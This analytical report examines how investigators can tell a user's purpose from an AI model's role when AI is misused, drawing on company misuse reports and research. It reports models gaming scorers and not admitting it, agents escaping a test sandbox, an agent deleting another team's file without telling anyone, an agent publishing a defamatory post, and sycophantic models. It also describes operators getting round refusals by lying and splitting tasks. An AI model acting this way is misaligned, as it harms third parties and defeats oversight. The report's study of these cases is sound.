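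In the dating-app case, the conversations lacked the information investigators needed. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any one exchange. Even so, in a few sampled cases Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Investigators learned about the scheme from other material, such as developer documents describing a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app.

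Some users also deliberately divide and disguise their work so that no single conversation reveals its aim. This is one reason OpenAI (2025) says it focuses on patterns of behavior "rather than isolated model interactions".

Looking at a wider pattern can clear someone as well as incriminate them. If Dana's account also contained appeals for five other shelters, each with its own sick dog and matching donor, the placeholder explanation would be hard to believe. If it instead contained three years of honest newsletters and a note reminding her to find a real case for the appeal, that explanation would be much more likely. But an investigator who already suspects fraud may read the same newsletters as cover. The published reports don't show how often a pattern that looked malicious turned out to be innocent, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works.

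### The biology cases

Patterns are least conclusive in biology, where much research is dual use, meaning the same findings may help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's September report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Three concerned research on viruses, and two concerned venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. Anthropic does not name the countries or institutions. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm.

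The evidence of purpose is thin. In one case, a grant application suggested that civilians were pursuing the research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In another, a researcher told Claude to keep the identities of some substances vague in progress reports for a national research program. In a third, the researchers cited articles about the dual-use nature of their field.

All of these facts have innocent explanations. Military institutes also study diseases to protect troops, and scientists may conceal unpublished results or results their employer treats as secret. A careful scientist would cite warnings about misuse. Such a citation shows at most that the researcher knew of a risk, which is relevant to recklessness but far from enough to show purpose.

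Anthropic argues that open malice often suggests an unsophisticated user, because capable people hide what they are doing. Hiding is easier in dual-use research, where almost any request has a plausible benign explanation. The argument is a reasonable warning against relying on what users say, but it would be dangerous as a rule for judging individuals. If stating a bad purpose counts against a scientist, and not stating one can be taken as a sign of sophistication, then nothing the scientist writes to Claude can count in their favor.

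Other cases in the same report also suggest the claim is too broad. Three groups working for Iranian state propaganda bodies hid their location when they signed up, then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. The manager in Moscow worked within a real procurement network and put the evasion of trade controls in writing. People with state backing can be careless with a model, perhaps because they think of it as office software. Anthropic may still be right about biology, where researchers have more reason to be careful, but five cases it selected itself can't establish this.

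The user may also not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet program that developed biological weapons under civilian cover. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real aim only after being promoted to an inner circle.

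If one of those researchers had used an AI model, a complete record of the conversations would have shown an honest person asking legitimate questions. The people who ran the program were the ones who intended to build a weapon, so an investigator who examined only the researcher's state of mind would have correctly cleared the researcher but failed to discover the weapon. Criminal law covers people used in this way under the doctrine of innocent agency. For a developer, knowing who funds and directs a project may therefore matter more than knowing what the user believes, but such evidence can make researchers look guilty because of where they work.

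Anthropic has concluded that it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields. Its automated filter for dangerous biology let most of the venom and toxin work through, as intended, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons. The company now argues for offering its most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users. These programs check who users are before they begin, which is easier than working out afterward what they meant.

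### Share of the work and share of the purpose

In most of these cases, a person typed requests and a model answered them, but the evidence looks different when the model does most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group called GTG-1002, which the company believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

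The operators also falsely told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually.

In the full report, Anthropic says that people chose the targets, and Claude then explored the organizations' systems, looked for weaknesses and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the move from exploration to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

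These figures measure the AI's share of the labor, which can be counted in hours or requests. Purpose can't be counted that way, so the figures don't show that the AI was 80 to 90% responsible or that the people had only a small part in the plan. If a man pays a crew to strip the copper from a rival's warehouse, the theft is his purpose even if he lifts nothing himself.

Investigators can better identify the purpose by asking whose choice would have changed the direction of the work. If the operators had picked a different company, all of Claude's effort would have gone there instead, but they would still have been spying on the same company if Claude had searched a different database first. The minutes that people spent on approvals mattered much more than their length suggests, because each approval was a chance to stop. Someone who reads a summary of a planned break-in and approves it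 has made a deliberate, informed choice, even if it took only a moment.

Claude contributed to the means by deciding which systems looked most valuable and writing code to get into them. Of the three patterns, this was a user-directed plan in which Claude chose many of the smaller steps.

The operators' false account of the work suggests that they expected Claude to refuse if they told the truth, so they can hardly claim to have thought the work was acceptable. It also means that if one attributes an aim to Claude based on what it was told, that aim was to test a client's defenses. The two sides therefore lacked the common knowledge that Bratman describes. However, the claim that the operators deceived Claude comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it because a model that was tricked looks better than one that knowingly helped. The company hasn't published the conversations, so outsiders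 can't judge how convincing the story was.

By 2026, Anthropic was finding this way of working among criminals and lone activists as well as groups linked to governments. One Russian-speaking group, whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with state espionage, had automated most of its operations. Its human operator mainly edited the reusable instructions that directed the agents. Another group, which appears to have been based in Changsha, China, and included two undergraduates, ran 13 agents that collected material on a schedule with nobody present. According to Anthropic, people in these operations kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets and reviewing results.

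When AI agents run by themselves, investigators should look for evidence of a user's purpose in standing instructions, target lists and approvals, where it is concentrated, rather than spread across hundreds of messages as it is when a person types each request. In an influence operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, hundreds of sessions used the same file, which gave Claude the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. Such a file can be excellent evidence of what its writer wanted, but it is weaker evidence against a colleague who only started a session, especially if the colleague had never opened the file.

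How people spend their limited time can also suggest what they want. The Changsha group's agents targeted organizations around the world, but its members did hands-on work only against victims in China. They may have cared most about those targets or found them easiest to reach, and the pattern gives investigators a reason to find out which.

A person who delegates to an AI may also have a clear purpose but know little about the details. Anthropic describes criminals who gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a large set of targets, and let it work out how. Many of them may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. They still meant to steal, like a burglar who tries every door on a street without knowing who lives there. It would be harder to prove a charge that required them to know a particular fact, such as that a database held medical records.

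### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies reporting on the misuse of their own products. They have reasons to play down failures, but also to publicize dramatic threats, because these make their models look powerful and their safety teams look effective. Still, the reports contain admissions that a purely promotional document would leave out. Anthropic acknowledges, for instance, that Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest in China but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

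The choice of cases is a more serious problem for anyone trying to learn how users usually reveal their purpose. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are notable and novel, not typical of misuse. Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the techniques. Users who wrote down what they were doing are easier to catch and make clearer examples, so frank briefings and self-declared scammers are probably overrepresented. The reports can show that such evidence exists, but not how common it is.

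Each company also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI could not determine whether the users behind the supposed Hong Kong firm ever sent their emails. Its main source on the fake dating service was what the scammers had typed. They appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify their figures.

Users may exaggerate, particularly when they are writing to impress a superior. The reports on Chinese "cyber special operations" that mentioned the Takaichi campaign claimed hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The posts OpenAI found from that campaign had reached almost nobody, and the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, though OpenAI notes that it probably found only part of the activity. Even an exaggerated claim can be good evidence of what the user wanted to achieve.

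Sometimes the company investigating an influence operation is also its target. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two sets of accounts, both probably from China. One produced posts blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. The other criticized American tariffs and technology policy, and appeared to be connected to a network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Some of the evidence of purpose is direct, since one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users behind the second set belonged to. It also has a commercial interest in how the public sees data centers, which is a reason to want outside confirmation of its findings.

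The GTG-1002 report drew the most outside criticism. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report gave no technical indicators others could use to look for the attack, and that the techniques were all off the shelf. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene. Anthropic has since published indicators for many of its 2026 cases, though only short phrases from the conversations.

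Klein told CyberScoop that people had to build the framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% refers to tactical work during the attacks, so it appears to exclude the work of building the framework. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim about the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

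According to The Stack, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Some of Anthropic's competitors do release open models, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a particular finding is false. The objections from Beaumont and Easterly are more useful, because Anthropic could answer them by releasing more evidence.

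Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned the group's purpose. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice them, when they could have built their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to show Washington what they could do. Klein's reasons for blaming China included the choice of targets, links to earlier operations and a working day that ran from nine to six. This evidence helps identify the attackers, but it fits a group that wanted attention about as well as one that only wanted secrets.

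## What if the harmful idea came from the model?

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, people chose the targets, so their purpose was fairly clear even though Claude did most of the work. Investigators have a harder job when they can't find an instruction for the harmful step. The model may have come up with it, or the user may have asked for it in a message that no longer exists, or set things up so that they didn't need to ask.

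### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation of the project's policy on new code. Volunteers were struggling to keep up with the volume of poor submissions from coding agents, so the project now requires a human who can show that they understand each change.

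In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a minor speed improvement to Matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people keep agents working for days with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long, and Shambaugh regards it as defamatory.

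The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's account. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, and to blog often about its work and respond to comments on it. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the agent's post about him before it was published.

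If this account is true, the operator authorized a lawful goal, a public blog and replies that nobody would check. The agent itself chose Shambaugh as a target, researched him and made the accusations. In the terms used earlier, this is a plan with model-chosen means.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality, which OpenClaw calls a "soul" document. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its only firm rules were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Nothing in it suggested attacking anyone, but a person who tells an agent not to stand down makes a hostile reply to a rejection more likely. The operator doesn't know when those two headings appeared, and the agent may have added them itself, since OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the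 agent to edit it.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The account's activity record, described in an earlier post on The Shamblog, shows it working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh also notes that the research and writing came too quickly for a person to have done them by hand, and that the agent later apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll.

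Most of this evidence counts against a human impostor. It does much less to rule out an operator who gave the order, because someone can type "hit back at him" in a few seconds during a 59-hour run. On that point, Shambaugh relies heavily on the word of the operator, who has an obvious reason to play down their part. The operator's denial actually reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" left out.

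Outsiders have little else to check. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company had the whole record. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator also deleted the virtual machine and server the agent ran on. The soul document could be invented. The agent's own statements contradict each other, since it wrote in one comment that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, and also that it had deployed itself and given itself this advice.

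The evidence about what the operator did afterward is better. When the agent reported the angry response, the operator told it to "act more professional", and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The operator therefore left the agent on after learning that something was wrong, regardless of who thought of the post.

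Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario doesn't matter much, because personal harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. He is right about prevention, but the scenario matters a great deal for blame, since the explanation he considers most likely involves a careless operator and the next most likely involves one who meant to hurt him.

### How often agents take steps nobody asked for

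Some readers of Shambaugh's blog doubted that an agent would do such a thing on its own. Tests of how often agents misbehave without instruction give a rough idea of how surprising that would be.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating means tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The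 user wanted disk space, much as Dana wanted rent money, and the agent chose a means that hurt someone else.

The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They matter to an investigator because they affect which explanation of a harmful step is more likely. Suppose an agent cheated and some of its user's messages are missing. Call the model's rate of uninstructed cheating *r*, and the share of users who would have told it to cheat *h*. If the model always cheats when told to, then:

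chance that nobody told it to = r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h]

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance that nobody told it to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 97% |

*Cheating rates from Gray Swan and Faisal. The last column assumes that h is 2%.*

An investigator who found identical gaps in both users' logs would therefore have some reason to suspect the user of GPT-6.2 Astra but very little reason to suspect the user of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

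The 2% is made up, though, and nobody knows the real figure. If 10% of users would ask for cheating, the result for Claude Fable 5.2 would drop from 67% to 27%. The measured rates are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which would put the result between 37% and 79%. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

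A model's cheating rate also depends on its circumstances, which is a more basic difficulty. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When agents were given new problems and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not.

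An average over 25 scenarios could therefore be far too low or far too high for the situation an investigator cares about. Vaid's results also mean that a step nobody instructed can still have been influenced. If Dana had left last year's appeal in the shared folder, and it included an invented greyhound, she might have made the assistant much more likely to make up another dog without telling it to. MJ Rathbun's operator said that the agent had spent some of its early days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but nobody can now say what it picked up there.

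The type of misconduct matters too, because a model that often cheats on tasks may rarely attack critics. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports from users whose agents misbehaved. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories. About 43% involved overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and only 2% unauthorized communication, the category closest to Shambaugh's case. These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because they are unverified and people whose agents behaved well had nothing to report. Users also have a motive to say that they never asked for what happened.

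Nobody can reasonably dismiss the idea that an agent might take a harmful step to finish an assigned task, because a company has confirmed its agents' part in at least one serious incident. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement within days of Hugging Face's disclosure.

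Asking the agent what happened is unlikely to help. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Checking the work afterward isn't fully reliable either. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be wrong about whether an agent cheated, and avoids this problem by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect.

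The best estimate for a particular case would come from giving the same model the same instructions and history many times. An engineer with Dana's log could do this and count how often the assistant invents a sick dog. This is impossible for MJ Rathbun, because no outsider knows which model wrote the post or what was in its memory at the time. If a message were missing from Dana's log, even a perfect count wouldn't show whether she had asked for the dog. If the assistant invented one in 90 runs out of 100, an investigator would know that Dana didn't need to ask, but she could still have done so.

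### Leaving the means open

A user who wants something done but would rather not order it can give a vague instruction and hope the model does it. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, only about 15% of people asked for honesty when they set a dial between accuracy and profit. Requests for cheating also increased when participants trained the program on examples, which spared them from spelling out what it should do. The pattern held whether they chose to delegate or had to.

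The dial wasn't really vague, so its results don't show that vague instructions are usually dishonest. Because the task was to report die rolls, the only way to make more money was to report false ones, and anyone who set the dial to profit could work that out. The setting let people avoid putting the lie into words, but it left no doubt about what would happen.

Most vague requests to a model differ in this respect. A user who asks it to "generate money quickly", as in Carro and Lagnado's story, could get a list of odd jobs. Dana's request for $15,000 in a month allows for a raffle, a letter to past donors or an honest appeal about the rent. A user who believed there were many lawful ways to do the task had no particular reason to expect a crime. But if the user knew that every lawful way had failed and asked for the result anyway, the request starts to look like the dial.

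What the user has already seen matters too. The first time the assistant invents a patient, Dana can say she never imagined it would, but not if she notices the invention when she reads the page and gives the same instruction the next month. A company that deploys an agent for thousands of customers gets this warning much sooner than any one of them, through complaints and its own tests, so it would struggle to claim surprise at something its model does in half of all runs.

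It also matters whether the user avoided finding out. Criminal law has a doctrine, wilful blindness, for people who deliberately avoid learning the truth. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent not to ask before responding, which in effect meant keeping the operator uninformed. Alone, this is weak evidence of a guilty mind. The operator says it was their usual answer to comments of every sort, and people often delegate because they don't want interruptions. The evidence would be much stronger if the operator had reviewed the agent's routine posts and stopped reading only when an argument began.

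Human helpers make this kind of avoidance harder. Köbis and colleagues also compared how human and machine agents responded to instructions. The people giving instructions did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, but the machines were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Safeguards written for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

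An employee who objects to an order protects the victim and also creates evidence. If Dana's volunteer had said "but we don't have a sick dog", Dana would have had to answer, and her answer would have shown what she wanted. An assistant that complies gives her no objection to answer. If a user never said anything incriminating to a model, the log looks the same whether they had bad intentions that a more reluctant helper would have exposed or were an honest person who would have backed out at the first objection.

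These experiments involved small sums, and the only victims were the researchers who paid out the money. People may be more careful with a stranger's savings. The 15% figure therefore does not show what share of people who give AI agents open-ended goals are honest.

### Whom people blame

Jurors and the public will judge these cases partly by intuition. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, blame moved from the user to the AI once the AI had picked the crime. In their first study, 50 people read only the story in which a user asks for money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. Of the written explanations, 26% concerned intent or the ability to foresee the harm, 20% the AI's autonomy and 18% the breaking of a norm.

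The third study reversed the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. A new group of 160 participants rated them.

| Instruction | Who gave it, who hacked | Blame on the one who gave it | Blame on the one who hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking | Human, AI | 87 | 47 |
| Make money by hacking | AI, human | 57 | 87 |
| Make money | Human, AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money | AI, human | 26 | 94 |

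*Mean ratings from Carro and Lagnado, rounded.*

When the instruction included the hacking, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. When it did not, they blamed whoever had chosen to hack, but blamed a human more than an AI for that choice. They also blamed a human more than an AI for merely asking for money, so someone in Dana's position can expect about twice as much blame as an AI that made the same innocent request.

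Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a person to refuse, and an earlier study they cite, by Cheung and colleagues, supports this. When both parties were human, participants generally saw the one who carried out the act as more of a cause than the one who instigated it. When an AI followed the orders, they saw the instigator as the main cause, perhaps because they didn't believe the AI could have refused.

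The fourth study added the developer. In one version, the developer's security tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions and gave it similar ratings. Ratings of the AI hardly changed from the earlier study. As noted above, participants judged the user who had asked only for money less harshly than before, even though the new story made that user's behavior worse by adding that they had left the AI unsupervised.

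Even splitting the AI into parts had this effect. In the fifth study's story, a language model made the plan and a separate tool carried it out. Blame on the user who had asked only for money averaged 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. The split did not reduce blame on the user who had ordered the hacking, which was 93. A lawyer for someone like Dana would therefore want to describe the website's software in detail.

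These comparisons are less reliable than those within a single study because Carro and Lagnado recruited different people for each study. Participants in the later studies averaged about 45 years old, compared with 38 in the second study. Some of the fall in the user's ratings could come from these differences between participants. The user's blame rating for the same basic story was 45 in the first study and 50 in the second, so differences of a few points mean little, but a fall of 22 points is harder to attribute to a change of participants.

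Other research has found mixed patterns. Carro and Lagnado list studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the human less than the system, which fits their own results. But in a study of medical care, people blamed humans and AI systems about equally, and in one set on a farm, they blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision. Another study found that people who attribute a mind to an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. A jury's view might then depend on whether Dana's assistant had a name and a friendly manner, though neither has anything to do with what she knew.

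A brief story about a bank hack also leaves out most of what makes real cases difficult, and nobody's liberty or money depended on the participants' answers. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that the intentions in the story could be less clear than they assumed. For example, a person who tells an AI to hack a bank might be testing the bank's security, and participants who were told this was possible might have answered differently.

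### Can a model change what a user wants?

A conversation can change the user's intention, which this report has so far treated as a fixed fact for an investigator to discover. Dana may have opened the chat with no thought of deceiving anyone, then got the idea, and later the willingness, from the replies.

Advice from a machine can make people less honest. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) had participants read advice before a die-rolling task in which they could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged lying increased it, while advice that encouraged honesty had no effect. AI-written advice had about the same effect as human advice, even when participants knew where it came from. The participants already had a reason to lie, and the advice seems to have made them feel they had permission.

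Models often give permission without actively persuading anyone, because they tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again.

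*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports similar effects among 3,285 people who chatted with models about politics. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one that challenged them had the opposite effect. Yet participants saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased. A user whose intention has hardened in this way may sincerely deny that the model had any influence.

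These findings concern people who already leaned one way. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested whether a model could sway people who had no such leaning. Participants took a quiz with a reward for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than humans working for a bonus, even when steering people toward wrong answers, so it could talk people into choices that cost them money. But accepting a false answer in a quiz changes a person's belief without giving them a new goal.

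None of these experiments shows a model giving an ordinary person the intention to commit a serious crime, and no ethics board would approve an attempt to do so. They do support the weaker claim that a model can make someone surer of a grievance and less inclined to make peace, and can make cheating for money feel acceptable. Developers haven't eliminated this tendency. In Gray Swan's sycophancy test, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% in November 2026, where 0% would be ideal.

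James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in North Carolina in November 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to murder him, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT fueled her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her kill him and get away with it. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that Gates describes the chatbot as an "echo chamber", and that OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police.

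These claims come from only one side, a man whose case against OpenAI is stronger the more ChatGPT contributed. He is also the one who describes his wife's beliefs as delusions. As in the misuse cases, the ban doesn't confirm his version.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT supplied the means, by giving her a plan, and strengthened her motive, by encouraging beliefs that made killing him seem justified or necessary. The chat record should be fairly good evidence about the plan, because it shows who wrote what and when. If she had asked for a way to kill him and ChatGPT had written one, the goal would be hers and the means at least partly the model's.

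The second point is harder to prove. It would help to know whether she mentioned abuse before ChatGPT did, and whether she had already said the same things to friends, a doctor or a lawyer. If she had, ChatGPT could have strengthened her intention but could not have created it. Gates's own phrase, "echo chamber", fits strengthening an intention better than creating one, because a literal echo chamber returns what a person puts in. It would also matter whether ChatGPT ever questioned her account. An assistant that agreed forty times may have had a large effect without contributing any new ideas, and measuring that indirect influence is a separate problem.

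An engineer can resend her messages to ChatGPT and see how often it produces a plan, but nobody can have her relive the same months with a more skeptical chatbot, or with none, to see whether she would have made the same decision. Experiments with thousands of people can show that sycophancy shifts opinions on average, but that could be true even if it had no effect on her.

If the allegations are true, ChatGPT's influence would not mean that she lacked the intention to kill. People often get intentions from friends, books and bad advice, and the *Model Penal Code* defines purpose by a person's conscious object, regardless of where it came from. The influence would matter more to the claim against OpenAI, which depends on how its product affected her.

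## Can a transcript show who contributed what?

If James Gates's lawsuit reaches trial, the lawyers may spend days arguing over which parts of the alleged plan came from his wife and which came from ChatGPT. The transcript should show who wrote each message, but it is harder to tell who contributed each idea, because the person and the model keep responding to each other. Researchers have built several tools for tracing contributions through a conversation, mostly to help engineers find faults or to help people see how much they rely on AI. Nobody designed these tools for criminal cases, but they are the best available.

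### Why detecting AI-written text doesn't help

Whoever writes a text may not have planned what it says. A program that detects AI-written text analyzes only wording, so it would tend to attribute a scheme to whichever of the person or the model wrote it up, even if the other devised it.

Detectors are also unreliable at identifying how a model took part. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested five existing methods on a mixture of texts that a model had edited and texts that it had created from a short description. On text from GPT-2, a small older model, three of the five were barely better than guessing, and the best was right 78% of the time. The best score on text from a newer model was 85%.

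Their solution is to mark the text as the model writes it. The model favors one random half of its vocabulary when it edits and a different random half when it creates, and a program later counts the words to tell which it did. This raised accuracy to 80% for GPT-2 and 98% for the newer model, but it works only if the company running the model cooperates. Even a perfect mark would not show who was responsible for the lie in Dana's case. If she had typed "write an appeal for Biscuit, who needs an operation", the mark would correctly show that the model created the page, but the lie would have been hers.

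### How CoTrace counts contributions

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, work from the whole conversation instead of the finished text. Their program, CoTrace, treats a goal as an outcome plus a set of requirements. The outcome is what the two parties are trying to produce, such as Dana's appeal. A requirement is the smallest condition that someone can check with a yes or a no, such as "the appeal gives a surgery date". CoTrace then works in four steps:

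1. A language model splits each message into actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting, and labels each one. A "shaper" action proposes a goal, an idea or a condition. An "executor" action carries one out. Everything else is "other".
2. The language model lists the requirements for each outcome and records which actions created, revised or deleted them. A passing suggestion doesn't count until someone adopts it as binding.
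3. For each requirement, the language model scores how much each earlier action influenced it. An action that deals with the requirement itself has direct influence and scores 4 or 5, with 5 for the actions in the message that introduced it. An action that only led to the requirement has indirect influence and scores 1 to 3. Unrelated actions score 0.
4. The program adds up the scores for each party and each role.

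In symbols, the contribution of party *p*, acting in role *k*, to requirement *r* is:

M(p, k, r) = sum of I(a → r) over every action *a* that *p* took in role *k*

Here I(a → r) is the influence score from step 3. Adding M over all requirements gives each party's contribution to the whole goal. When Dana asked for more urgency and the assistant added a surgery date, the assistant would score 5 for introducing the date. Dana might score 3 for the request that led to it, so the assistant would get 5/8 of the credit for shaping that requirement.

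CoTrace counts only stated goals, and Kim and colleagues deliberately do not try to infer hidden intentions. If Dana had planned to deceive donors all along but never wrote it down, her score would be the same.

### Who shapes what

Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 publicly shared conversations covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, the models accounted for 11–26% of the goal-shaping and 96–99% of the execution. They rarely set the overall outcome, contributed more to the smaller goals within it, and contributed most to individual requirements. As conversations about data analysis went on, the models began introducing more requirements than the users did.

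This pattern matters for harmful plans because they are often unlawful due to a detail. Dana's overall goal was innocent, and Biscuit was one requirement among many. A model that contributed a small share of the total could still have supplied the part that deceives people.

Users and assistants also influence each other's contributions indirectly. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had introduced after some influence from the assistant. In 18 of them, the user thought of something to add or change while looking at a draft or other material from the conversation, much as Dana saw the matching donor and asked whether the donor needed a name. They also examined 30 requirements that assistants had introduced under the user's influence. The most common pattern, found in 14 of these, was an assistant making a vague goal or preference concrete, as happened with the surgery date.

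Chatbots introduced a larger share of the requirements than autonomous agents did, even though agents have more freedom to act. The chatbots' share was 33% in writing tasks, 47% in data analysis and 38% in planning, compared with 5%, 6% and 18% for agents. Because the conversations came from different collections, Kim and colleagues also ran simulations that kept the models and tasks the same. When an agent had to send its partner a message before each tool use, its share of the requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%.

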